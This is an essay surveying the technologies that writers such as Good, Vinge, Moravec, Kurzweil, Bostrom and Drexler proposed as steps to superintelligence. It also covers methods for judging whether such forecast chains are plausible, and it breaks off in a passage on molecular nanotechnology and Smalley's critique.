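# Technological stepping stones to superintelligence: how plausible are the proposed paths?

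## Which technologies were supposed to lead to superintelligence, and in what order?

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in nearly every field. Since the 1980s, a small group of engineers, computer scientists and philosophers has tried to work out what people would have to build first. Their answers include robots the size of a blood cell, brain scanners and implants, genetic enhancement, and much faster computers. Here, a step is any technology that one of these writers places on the way to superintelligence. A step is a prerequisite if the next step cannot happen without it, and an accelerator if it only brings the next step sooner. The writers rarely make this distinction, so a list in date order can look like a chain of prerequisites even when its author didn't intend it as one.

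The singularity is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future radically different and hard to predict. The word gets this meaning largely from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the text of a talk for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) traced the term to a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress, but Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. He thought that without such intellect people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

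The British statistician I. J. Good gave the reason to expect so abrupt a change. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas, lists a 1951 remark by Alan Turing that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", as well as a 1959 version of Good's own argument.

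Good's argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that an ultraintelligent machine already exists. He gave one condition for building it, which was that people would first have to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. He thought a theory of how groups of neurons store meaning and memories would help, and that someone would more likely than not build the machine before the end of the twentieth century. Later writers mostly adopted his idea of an explosion and argued about which developments would lead to it.

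### Three early lists

K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) is mainly about molecular manufacturing, in which molecular machines that Drexler called assemblers would build products by guiding reactive molecules to chosen positions. Drexler expected AI design software to help engineers with machinery too intricate to lay out by hand, which would bring assemblers sooner. Assemblers would then build computers so small and fast that thinking machines could run on them at many times the speed of a brain.

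The forecast by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did not depend on assemblers. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years, and *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, gives the calculation. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying about ten results a second, and a computer-vision program needs at least 100 instructions per result. That makes a billion instructions per second for the retina alone. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, so Moravec chose a compromise factor of 10,000, which gives 10 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years. On that trend, a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal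 computer would in forty.

The estimate depends mostly on the compromise factor, which is a guess. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec says he later extrapolated by volume instead and got 100 trillion.

Moravec considered hardware a prerequisite, but expected the software to come through robots, which would retrace the evolution of animal minds. General-purpose robots would appear by about 2000. They would then learn from success and trouble, and by about 2020 they might carry a simulator of the world to rehearse actions before taking them. Around 2030, engineers would begin to join these robots to reasoning programs the AI industry had been developing separately. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec gives each stage a decade, with reasoning in the 2030s and machines that could replace people in every essential task after 2050.

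In Moravec's account, very capable robots come first, and they then perform an operation that lets people keep up with the machines. A robot surgeon scans the brain of a conscious patient one thin layer at a time, writes a program that models the layer, checks the program against the living tissue and then removes the tissue, until the whole mind runs on a computer. This is a version of whole brain emulation, or uploading, in which software reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain. Moravec saw little promise in genetic engineering because neurons switch less than a thousand times a second, so a genetically engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot".

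Vinge's 1993 talk has no sequence. It lists four means by which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users
- interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvement of the human intellect

The three computer routes depend largely on better hardware. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a later version of the same text, adds that the biological route does too, indirectly. Faster computers are therefore the one requirement all four routes share. Vinge based his dates on the hardware trend, citing Moravec, and wrote that he would be surprised if superintelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also described how it might never arrive. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers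 of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and hardware progress might level off before closing that gap.

He thought the routes that start from people, which he called intelligence amplification, were very likely easier than pure AI. He argued that the hardest development problems are already solved in humans, so building up from a person ought to be easier than finding out what a person is and then making a machine that is all of that.

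By 2010 the list had shifted. Vinge (2010), in notes for a talk at an AI conference, names artificial intelligence, intelligence amplification, computer networks plus humanity, and "Digital Gaia", a world with networked sensors, processors and actuators in nearly every object and in human bodies. Biological enhancement no longer has its own entry. Vinge mentions mind uploads and virtual realities, which enthusiasts had concentrated on for twenty years, as only part of the range of possibilities. He considered the breadth of that range one of the strongest arguments that the singularity would happen, since so many different projects might lead to it. The argument is weaker than it looks if the projects can all fail for the same reason, and by his own account they depend on the same hardware.

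### Kurzweil's sequence

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted computing on the scale of a brain around 2020 and direct links between brains and machines about ten years later. In a later interview, *Ray Kurzweil* on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he traces his best-known forecast, human-level AI in 2029, to the same book. His work includes early text-recognition software, electronic synthesizers and reading devices for blind people. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical portrait, credits him with deep technological expertise and says he is named on dozens of patents.

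*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) gives the fullest sequence of any of these writers' works. Kurzweil bases it on his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that the power of information technologies doubles about every year, growing a thousandfold in ten years and a billionfold in thirty. He places three revolutions on that curve: genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR). The label "robotics" is misleading, because he means strong AI, the older name for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive tasks. He sometimes also uses "strong AI" for machines that exceed humans.

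Genetics comes first. In a question-and-answer summary of the book, Kurzweil expected it to peak in the 2010s, when gene therapy, RNA interference (which turns off chosen genes) and tissues grown from a patient's own cells would overcome most major diseases and slow ageing dramatically. These treatments keep people alive for what follows but do nothing to bring about nanotechnology or strong AI. Kurzweil thought biology could never match what engineers would be able to build.

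Nanotechnology was to mature in the 2020s. Table-top devices would make almost any product from cheap raw materials, and nanobots, robots the size of a blood cell, would patrol the bloodstream, destroying pathogens and correcting errors in DNA. Billions of nanobots in the brain's capillaries would scan the brain from within. They would also supply full-immersion virtual reality, a simulated environment that convinces all the senses. In *The Singularity*, Kurzweil explains that the nanobots would block the signals from a person's real senses and replace them with the signals the brain would receive in the virtual environment. When the person wanted to return to ordinary reality, the nanobots would stay inactive. They would also connect neurons with one another and with machines, so that in the 2030s the nonbiological part of human intelligence would come to predominate.

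Virtual reality is a product of the nanobots in this scheme. Strong AI does not wait for it.

According to Kurzweil, strong AI needs both hardware and software. He estimated that 10 quadrillion (10^16) calculations per second would provide a functional equivalent of the whole brain, a thousand times Moravec's 1989 figure, and expected that much computing to cost about $1,000 by 2020. The software would come from reverse-engineering the brain. By his account, scanning resolution was doubling roughly every year, researchers already had models of a couple of dozen brain regions, and effective models of every region would follow by the mid-2020s. At that stage, the models would give AI researchers additional techniques, not a copy of a particular brain.

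In chapter 5 of the book, Kurzweil considers whether strong AI or nanotechnology will come first. The argument for AI is that superhuman AI could solve any remaining design problems in full nanotechnology. But nanotechnology would also supply the hardware for strong AI, and nanobot scans of the brain would help with the software. Kurzweil accepts both arguments and says that either technology can assist the other. He predicts that full molecular nanotechnology will arrive first, around 2025, and strong AI a few years later, around 2029.

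The AI forecast depends on the nanotechnology forecast less than the order suggests. The scans would only "facilitate" the software, so they would speed up its development but not be essential to it. The hardware looks more like a prerequisite, but it might have been one only for cheap and widespread computing. A first machine did not need the new manufacturing, since in Kurzweil's own summary supercomputers reach 10^16 calculations per second around 2010, some fifteen years before full nanotechnology. The chapter's title calls the revolutions "overlapping", although Kurzweil (2007), the text of a lecture from the previous year, says that they "will unfold in that order".

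A 2005 article on the site of IEET, an institute for the ethics of emerging technologies, also asked whether molecular manufacturing would arrive before AGI. It disclaimed any expertise in AI and left the order open, but judged general-purpose molecular manufacturing likely within ten years.

Kurzweil's forecast differs from Good's after 2029. He argued that a human-level machine would not immediately set off an intelligence explosion, because human-level intelligence is not much use for improving intelligence. A hundred people from a shopping mall would not get far if asked to improve human intelligence, even if they thought faster and remembered more. A hundred trained scientists and engineers would do better, and a million of them running at machine speed would do better still, but machines would need years to master all those skills. He therefore expected a period of consolidation and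 set the singularity at 2045, when the nonbiological intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

Kurzweil also places uploading after strong AI. In the 2006 lecture he put it in the 2040s, arguing that recreating a specific person is harder than making an intelligent entity of any kind. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), his latest book on the subject, keeps the 2029 date and the merging of human and artificial intelligence. It also keeps the nanobots, which are to connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to computers in the cloud in the 2030s.

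### Bostrom's five paths

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, returned to something like Vinge's format in 2014. His *Superintelligence* examines five paths: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, the improvement of biological cognition (mainly through genetic selection), brain-computer interfaces (devices that read signals from neurons, send signals to them, or both), and better networks and organisations. Any of the five might in principle lead to superintelligence without the others, and Bostrom thought AI was the most plausible. Nanotechnology is not among them. In a 2003 essay, he had treated nanomedicine and uploading as things that a superintelligence could provide.

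In an article for The Conversation, Bostrom gave no date of his own but cited a survey of leading AI researchers that put even odds on human-level machines by 2050. He also described how progress on one path could speed up another. Smarter humans would make faster progress in computer science, so enhancement would help machines overtake people sooner. To emulate a brain, researchers would freeze or vitrify it, slice it thinly, image the slices with an array of microscopes, trace the connections with software, and run the resulting map together with models of each type of neuron on a very large computer. Bostrom expected this research to contribute to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows elements from biology without copying a whole brain, before it produced even a crude emulation.

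Bostrom and Kurzweil disagree about what makes emulation hard. Bostrom thought it would take very sophisticated technologies but no deep theoretical breakthrough. Kurzweil called copying without understanding "very unrealistic". He argued that nobody can recreate a person atom by atom, so somebody has to know which features matter, and that requires grasping the basic principles of intelligence first. Both still expected AI to arrive before full emulation. Kurzweil thought the understanding needed for uploading would already have produced AI, while Bostrom thought partial emulation would probably produce it first.

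The table sorts the technologies by the role each author gives them. A route leads directly to superintelligence, an aid supports a route, and a result arrives because of another technology on the list.

| Author | Routes | Aids | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler (1986) | AI | Molecular manufacturing, which builds faster computers | Molecular manufacturing again, since automated design speeds it up |
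| Moravec (1988–89) | AI, by way of robots that learn | Cheaper computers; study of nervous systems | Transfer of human minds to machines |
| Vinge (1993, 2010) | AI; networks and their users; close interfaces; biological enhancement (1993); Digital Gaia (2010) | Computer hardware | Copying and merging of minds |
| Kurzweil (2005) | Strong AI; brains joined to machines by nanobots | Faster computers; brain scanning; nanotechnology | Full-immersion virtual reality; uploading |
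| Bostrom (2014) | AI; whole brain emulation; biological cognition; brain-computer interfaces; networks and organisations | Enhanced researchers and emulation work, both of which speed up AI | Nanomedicine; uploading on offer to everyone |

AI is the only route that all five authors share. Drexler and Kurzweil see molecular nanotechnology as an aid, and none of the five sees immersive virtual reality as a route.

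### How the technologies came to be grouped

The same technologies keep recurring partly because the writers who proposed them read one another and moved in the same circles. In *Book Review* (1986), Moravec discussed Drexler's *Engines of Creation* for the magazine *Technology Review* the year it came out. Drexler recalled in a 2018 talk that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, chaired his doctoral committee. Vinge's 1993 source list includes both Drexler and Moravec, and Kurzweil's blood-cell robots draw on designs by the nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas.

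Institutions strengthened the links between these technologies. Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in California in 1986 to prepare the public for nanotechnology, and it soon took an interest in AI too. Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI* notes strong similarities between the two fields. The Extropians, a Californian movement that formed around Max More's magazine *Extropy* from 1988, combined nanotechnology, uploading, life extension and machine intelligence into a single programme for overcoming human limits. Their email list gave people who worked on one of these a reason to care about the others.

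In 2002, the grouping appeared in a report sponsored by the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce. *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, edited by Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge, proposed that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science would advance together. Its stated aim was to improve human performance in areas including health, work and defence, and it covers much of the same ground as Kurzweil's three revolutions.

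The historian W. Patrick McCray tells the earlier part of this story in *The Visioneers* (2013). He uses the word "visioneers" for people who combine a sweeping vision of the future with engineering work and a talent for promoting both. His two main examples are Drexler and the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who designed space colonies in the 1970s. Drexler worked on O'Neill's ideas as a student before he turned to molecular engineering. McCray counts both projects among the responses to that decade's warnings about limits to growth.

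## How can one tell whether a chain of technologies is plausible?

To check a sequence of technologies, one has to ask how the failure of each would affect the rest. If a prerequisite fails, the next step can't happen, but if an accelerator fails, the next step is only delayed. Some technologies are alternatives, like AI and whole brain emulation on Bostrom's list, so if one fails, the other can take its place. A technology can also result from an earlier one, as Kurzweil's immersive virtual reality results from nanobots, and if the later technology fails, nothing earlier in the sequence is affected.

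Whether a technology is a prerequisite or only speeds up progress depends on the goal. Molecular manufacturing, for example, may be a prerequisite for nanobots in the brain but may only speed up the development of AI.

Most real arguments mix these relations. For example, in 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that Kurzweil's singularity would not arrive by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) sets the argument out step by step. Human-level AI needs both hardware and software, so each is a prerequisite. The software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Any one of these would be enough, so Allen has to show that none of the three will succeed by 2045. Duplicating brains has prerequisites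 of its own, since it requires both a good scan and knowledge of how the scanned parts behave.

### Testing a single step

Each step in the chain must be physically possible and at least partly demonstrated. There must also be a route from that demonstration to a useful scale, and the step must help with the next one.

A chain of technologies is impossible if it requires breaking the laws of nature, but being consistent with those laws does little to show that people could build it. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, distinguishes physical possibility (whatever does not contradict the laws of nature) from technical possibility (whatever people can build). In *If and Then* (2007), he complains that many promises about nanotechnology assume that whatever is physically possible is also technically possible.

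Nordmann's favourite example shows how a real demonstration can support a poor forecast. In 2002 paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute through a brain-computer interface, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. The draft minutes of a workshop on such devices suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, they might match natural speech by 2020. Speech at 150 words a minute would need roughly 6,000 bits a minute, if each letter takes eight bits. But very different curves can fit the same two measurements. A straight line gives about 170 bits a minute in 2020, and an exponential gives about 1.4 million.

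Nordmann's deeper objection was that patients produced each bit by an effort of concentration. Improving that method would not lead to transmitting thoughts, since nobody knew how particular thoughts correspond to processes in the brain. Researchers later got around part of this limit by decoding the movements that patients attempt when they try to speak, which does not require reading thoughts. To apply the test of scale, one therefore has to find out what limits a method and whether another method avoids that limit.

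A technology can also scale well but do little for the next step. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) gives the example of the "lab on a chip", which takes many more measurements from a single drop of blood. Enthusiasts expected it to transform diagnosis. Nordmann replied that doctors already had more physiological data than they could use, and that more data would help only after great advances in pathology, physiology and systems biology.

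The demonstration test is less informative for technologies that work only when they are complete. *Discontinuous paths*, a short post on routes to superintelligence, argues that most technology improves fairly smoothly but that brain emulation might not, because it copies a design that already exists. The post compares this to an advanced civilisation that keeps its nanotechnology locked up nearby. Years of progress in picking locks would produce no nanotechnology until the day they produced a great deal. The lack of a slightly intelligent emulation is therefore weak evidence against a complete one, although researchers can still test the scanning and the neuron models separately.

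### Chains and parallel routes

Suppose a forecast needs five steps in a row, each 70% likely given that the ones before it have succeeded. The chance that all five succeed is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chain will probably fail even though each step is likely to succeed. If three of the five turn out only to speed things up, just two prerequisites remain and the chance rises to 49%. Mistaking accelerators for prerequisites can therefore make a forecast look far less likely than it is.

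Additional parallel routes, by contrast, raise the chance of success. If five independent routes each have a 20% chance of working, the probability that all five fail is 0.8^5, or 33%, so there is a 67% chance that at least one works.

The chance that at least one route works depends heavily on whether the routes are independent. Suppose all five need some condition, such as continued growth in computing power, that has a 50% chance of holding. If each route has a 40% chance of working when the condition holds and no chance otherwise, its overall chance is still 20%. But if the routes are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one works is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6^5), or 46%. If all five always succeeded or failed together, that chance would be 20%, the same as for a single route.

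Vinge's argument from the breadth of projects also relies on parallel paths, and their shared need for better hardware lowers the odds in the same way. By his count in 2010, his four paths involved hundreds of thousands of serious researchers, many of them unaware that they were part of the enterprise. He described the paths as "concurrent and interacting", and said that watching them felt like watching an avalanche, not a trend. Interaction helps his case where progress on one path speeds up another, but the number of researchers is weak evidence of how many independent chances of success there are.

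A writer can also easily raise the total probability by listing more routes. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes this as the mirror image of an error people make with chains. Ten independent routes at 20% each give an 89% chance of at least one success, and a writer can get from five routes to ten by splitting each in two without lowering the estimates.

### Two opposite mistakes about long chains

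People often find a long chain more believable than they should. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people judge some detailed scenarios to be more likely than vaguer ones that include them. In one of their studies, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations for any reason. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and a break would follow. The second group gave the higher figure, although an invasion is only one of the ways a break could come about. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

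Each detail added to a story about the future makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* names detailed storytelling as one of two persistent problems in Kurzweil's book. The other is that he seems to have picked examples that suit his argument.

The usual remedy is to estimate the probability of each step and multiply. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has written about superintelligence since the 1990s, thinks this often does more harm than the mistake it is meant to correct. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction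 markets put his chance at 74%, and he went on to win the nomination.

Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, finds three errors in reasoning of this kind:

- People multiply the wrong probabilities. The chance of a late stage should assume that every earlier stage has succeeded, and it is hard to imagine how much that success would change one's view.
- People forget that there may be more than one way to reach a stage, so that some of the listed stages are not needed.
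- People prefer middling probabilities. Anyone who avoids figures such as 90% can push almost any outcome towards zero by listing enough stages.

The first error is a serious risk with the technologies in this sequence. If engineers had built nanobots that worked in the bloodstream, they would have solved problems of manufacture, power and control that look very hard today. Someone estimating at that point whether nanobots could scan a brain should give a higher probability than someone estimating now. The 70% in the five-step example is a conditional figure, but it is a good one only if whoever chose it pictured a world in which the earlier steps had worked.

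Yudkowsky concludes that people should not use the method at all, which goes too far. A single surprising result can't show that a 2% forecast was wrong, and *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a shorter encyclopedia entry, allows that a low estimate for Trump might have been reasonable in advance. Yudkowsky also cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds for cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, as an egregious case of the fallacy. Readers objected that he had not shown where Kaufman went wrong. One of them then pointed to Kaufman's estimate of about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. This reader argued that if they did go well, it would most likely be because cryonics had become large and successful, which would also improve the odds of revival. Another commenter, who had forecast for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team, said its top forecasters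 broke questions into stages all the time.

The three errors are more useful as a checklist than as a reason to stop multiplying probabilities. Anyone who rejects a 17% estimate should be able to say which step is unnecessary or which figure is too low.

### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann mainly objects to arguments that begin with an "if" and end as though the condition had already been met. For example, a writer might argue that if molecular manufacturing were achievable within 20 to 50 years, then society needs to prepare now for global abundance. Nordmann calls this move from a bare possibility to a demand for action "foreshortening the conditional". In terms of probability, the writer has treated the likelihood of abundance given molecular manufacturing as the likelihood of abundance overall. In a long chain of technologies, this can happen at every step. A writer may argue in one chapter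 that nanobots could scan a brain if they existed, then discuss the scan in the next chapter as though they did exist.

Nordmann contrasts human enhancement with global warming, where politicians and the public asked whether the trend was real and would continue before asking what to do about it. He thought that writers on enhancement had skipped the first two questions.

Some of Nordmann's examples support him less well than others. He objects to a passage in which Bostrom argued that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could be false. Nordmann thought Bostrom was inferring equal odds from uncertainty. But Bostrom had asked only that people consider the possibility, and the progress of AI since 2007 has made that look like good advice. It can also make sense to prepare for an unlikely event if it would be bad enough. Nordmann is right that larger consequences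 don't make the condition that leads to them more probable, but planners need to estimate both the probability and the consequences.

### Does every step arrive on schedule?

Kurzweil's answer to all worries about long chains was that technology as a whole accelerates in a regular way. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) presents this as a law of biological and technological evolution. Each stage of progress produces more capable methods, which people use to create the next stage. As a process becomes more productive, it also attracts more resources, so the rate of acceleration itself increases. When one method reaches its limits, as every method eventually does, another takes over and the exponential growth continues. His main evidence was computing, where he counted five successive kinds of hardware, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits.

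Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress doubled every decade. If nothing else changed, the progress made in T years, measured in years at the starting rate, would be (10 / ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1). A century's worth of progress would then take 30 years, and the twenty-first century would bring nearly 15,000 years' worth. His own figures are 25 years and about 20,000 years' worth, because he assumes that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

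Kurzweil uses this law to turn the question of whether a step is possible into the question of when it will happen. He tells of a Nobel laureate on a panel who said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that it would take a century at the current rate of progress, but concluded that it would take about 25 years because progress is accelerating. This conversion works only if the laureate meant a hundred years of research at a fixed pace, and if general progress is the kind that the problem needs. In terms of the five-step chain, Kurzweil sets every probability close to 100% and argues only about dates.

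Nordmann doubted that the trend in computing could support forecasts about other technologies. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, held partly because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to keep to it. No industry had a comparable plan for nanobots or for reading thoughts. He also doubted that technology was accelerating at all. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, had seen electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and nuclear power arrive, and he thought his own life since 1956 had brought less change. One reader of the article replied that a machine able to improve itself would be enough for a singularity, even if other technologies had not been accelerating. This reply is a fair defence of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, but it does not support Kurzweil's timetable.

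### Exponentials and S-curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, attacked the shape of the curve. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Growth usually follows a logistic curve, in which the rate depends both on how much growth has already happened and on how much room remains:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. Far below the ceiling, the curve is almost identical to an exponential. When the curve reaches 13% of the ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% higher, and Modis thinks most people would then notice the difference. At that point only about a sevenfold increase remains before growth stops. Total US oil production fitted an exponential well from 1859 to 1951, then followed the S-curve.

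In a reply published around 2001 on Edge, a website for debates among scientists, Kurzweil accepted that each technology follows an S-curve, but said that innovation starts a new one when the old one levels off, so that the series as a whole stays exponential. Modis responded that a series of small S-curves can itself form a large S-curve with its own ceiling. His example is the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which took three centuries and went through four phases of growth.

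Kurzweil and Modis have each drawn their preferred curve through the same historical data. Modis had collected 302 turning points, from the big bang to the Internet, and grouped them into 28 milestones. Kurzweil used the data for a central graph in *The Singularity Is Near*. When Modis extended the series as an exponential, the next milestones would come in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with a new one every six days by 2022. When he extended it as a logistic curve, the next two would come in 2033 and 2078. He admitted that the data were weak. One of the timelines consisted of his own guesses, and people may simply remember recent events better than distant ones.

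About twenty years after his first forecast, Modis reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the milestones due by 2018 on the exponential trend had appeared. He took this as support for the logistic curve. But in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts AI as a new milestone comparable to the Internet. This milestone came at least eight years before the 2033 date, and he now expects the next one around 2050. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, still maintains that the rise in novelty may soon slow. The result depends heavily on what he counts as a milestone.

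Modis's ceilings have not been reliable either. In 2005 he thought Internet use in the United States had already levelled off at 72% of the population, and that outside the US and the European Union it would level off at 33% for some time. Use has since gone well past both figures, though he did expect a second wave of growth after about a decade. His population curve for the last 2,000 years has a ceiling of 1,750 billion people, give or take 75%, while his curve for the twentieth century alone has a ceiling more than a hundred times lower. Modis is right that exponential growth ends, but one can tell very little from the early part of a curve about when it will end.

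### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves argued that the problems themselves get harder, rather than relying on the shape of a curve. As scientists look more deeply into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, and this "complexity brake" slows them down. Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, quotes their main example, the brain, in which evolution has shaped every structure for a particular job, whereas a computer has billions of identical transistors.

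Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain can't contain that much separate design because the genome holds far too little information to specify it, so most of the brain must consist of a few patterns repeated many times. His argument limits how long a description of the design has to be, but it doesn't show that scientists will find the description quickly, since a short set of rules can produce behaviour that takes a very long time to work out.

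AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, judged in 2015 that Allen had not given enough evidence to settle the question. He described progress as slow and the remaining distance as great, but he measured neither, so nobody could tell whether researchers would cover it by 2045. The brake is also more plausible for some of his three routes than for others. Allen thought AI built from scratch was far off and unlikely to improve fast, and that part of his argument now looks weak. AI has improved very fast since 2011, mostly without a detailed science of the brain, so a brake on neuroscience did not stop the route least dependent on neuroscience.

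The writer Ramez Naam applied the same idea to machines that design better machines, in a passage quoted by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. That figure seems inconsistent with the assumption that the team built something twice as intelligent as itself. If the same rule applies to the machine as to the team, the machine's successor is about 1.4 times as intelligent as the machine, the next improvement is about 1.2 times, and the series levels off at four times the team's intelligence. Naam's conclusion that there would be no runaway growth still holds after this correction, as long as difficulty rises that steeply and the machines have no advantage in numbers or speed.

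In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil eventually agreed to a condition on which his law depends, that nobody may extend an exponential trend without first making sure that the methods needed to continue it "are available and will not saturate". For computers, he could name possible successors to the silicon chip and point to a century of falling costs. But nobody had yet built a nanobot that could work in a brain, so he had no trend in nanobot cost or performance to extend.

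## Can molecular nanotechnology be built?

Kurzweil's nanobots and Drexler's fast computers both depend on molecular manufacturing. Molecular manufacturing depends on mechanosynthesis, which means forming or breaking a chosen chemical bond by mechanically positioning the reacting parts. Chemists normally mix enormous numbers of molecules and let them collide at random. In mechanosynthesis, a tool carries a single reactive molecule to one spot and lets it react only there.

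For decades, the argument over whether molecular nanotechnology could work relied mostly on theory. Experiments published since December 2025 support Drexler on the basic chemistry, but they are still very far from a factory, let alone a nanobot.

### Drexler's designs

Drexler first published the idea in 1981, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, an online discussion of the physics, notes that he proposed to start by engineering proteins, which already work as molecular machines in cells.

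*Engines of Creation*, five years later, was bolder and less technical. It described assemblers as tiny mobile devices that could "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, quoted this phrase when it looked into the subject around 2015. Drexler later told its staff that he was less certain of this version than of the one in *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book that grew out of his MIT doctoral thesis.

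In *Nanosystems* the mobile assemblers give way to a factory that could sit on a desk. Conveyors carry molecules to fixed positioning devices, the smallest devices join them into parts, and larger devices join those parts into bigger ones. Open Philanthropy lists the book's targets, which include:

- positioning reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre)
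- more than a million operations per second from each device
- assembling a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours
- computers that perform 10^16 instructions per second on one watt
- production systems that can double their own capital stock in under 10,000 seconds

The computing target is much of the reason writers on superintelligence are interested in molecular nanotechnology. It equals Kurzweil's estimate for the whole brain and would use less power than a torch bulb.

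A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. A device that performs a million operations per second completes 10^10 operations in 10,000 seconds. If each operation adds one atom, the factory needs about 5 × 10^15 devices working at once to meet the one-kilogram target in that time.

Heat is an obvious source of errors. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* describes a proposed molecular arm of a few million atoms, about 100 nanometres long, with roughly 100 moving parts. At that size the constant jiggling of atoms pushes the arm off target. A standard formula gives the typical size of the wobble:

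σ = √(k_B T / k_s)

Here T is the absolute temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and k_s is the stiffness of the arm. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the tip wobbles by about 0.02 nanometres at room temperature. Suppose the nearest wrong site is 0.25 nanometres away. The tip is closer to the wrong site than the right one only if it strays more than 0.125 nanometres towards it, over six times its usual wobble, which happens less than once in a billion tries.

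In theory, therefore, a stiff enough arm solves the positioning problem. But a correctly positioned molecule can still react in the wrong way. Drexler proposed choosing the reactions carefully, and he calculated that suitable ones would be as reliable as the switching operations in a digital computer.

Molecular nanotechnology has little to do with what most people now mean by nanotechnology. The Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology* uses the official American definition, which covers the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. This includes carbon nanotubes, coatings, fine powders and many other materials made in bulk by ordinary chemistry, so good sales of nanomaterials are no evidence that nanobots are coming. Congress appropriated about $21.8 billion for nanotechnology research between 2000 and 2016, and very little of it went towards Drexler's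 factory. Drexler had popularised the word in the 1980s and later switched to "molecular manufacturing" to avoid the confusion.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. Smalley said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had led him into nanotechnology. According to *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, public fear of "grey goo", runaway machines that copy themselves, led him to write a 2001 article against the idea for *Scientific American*.

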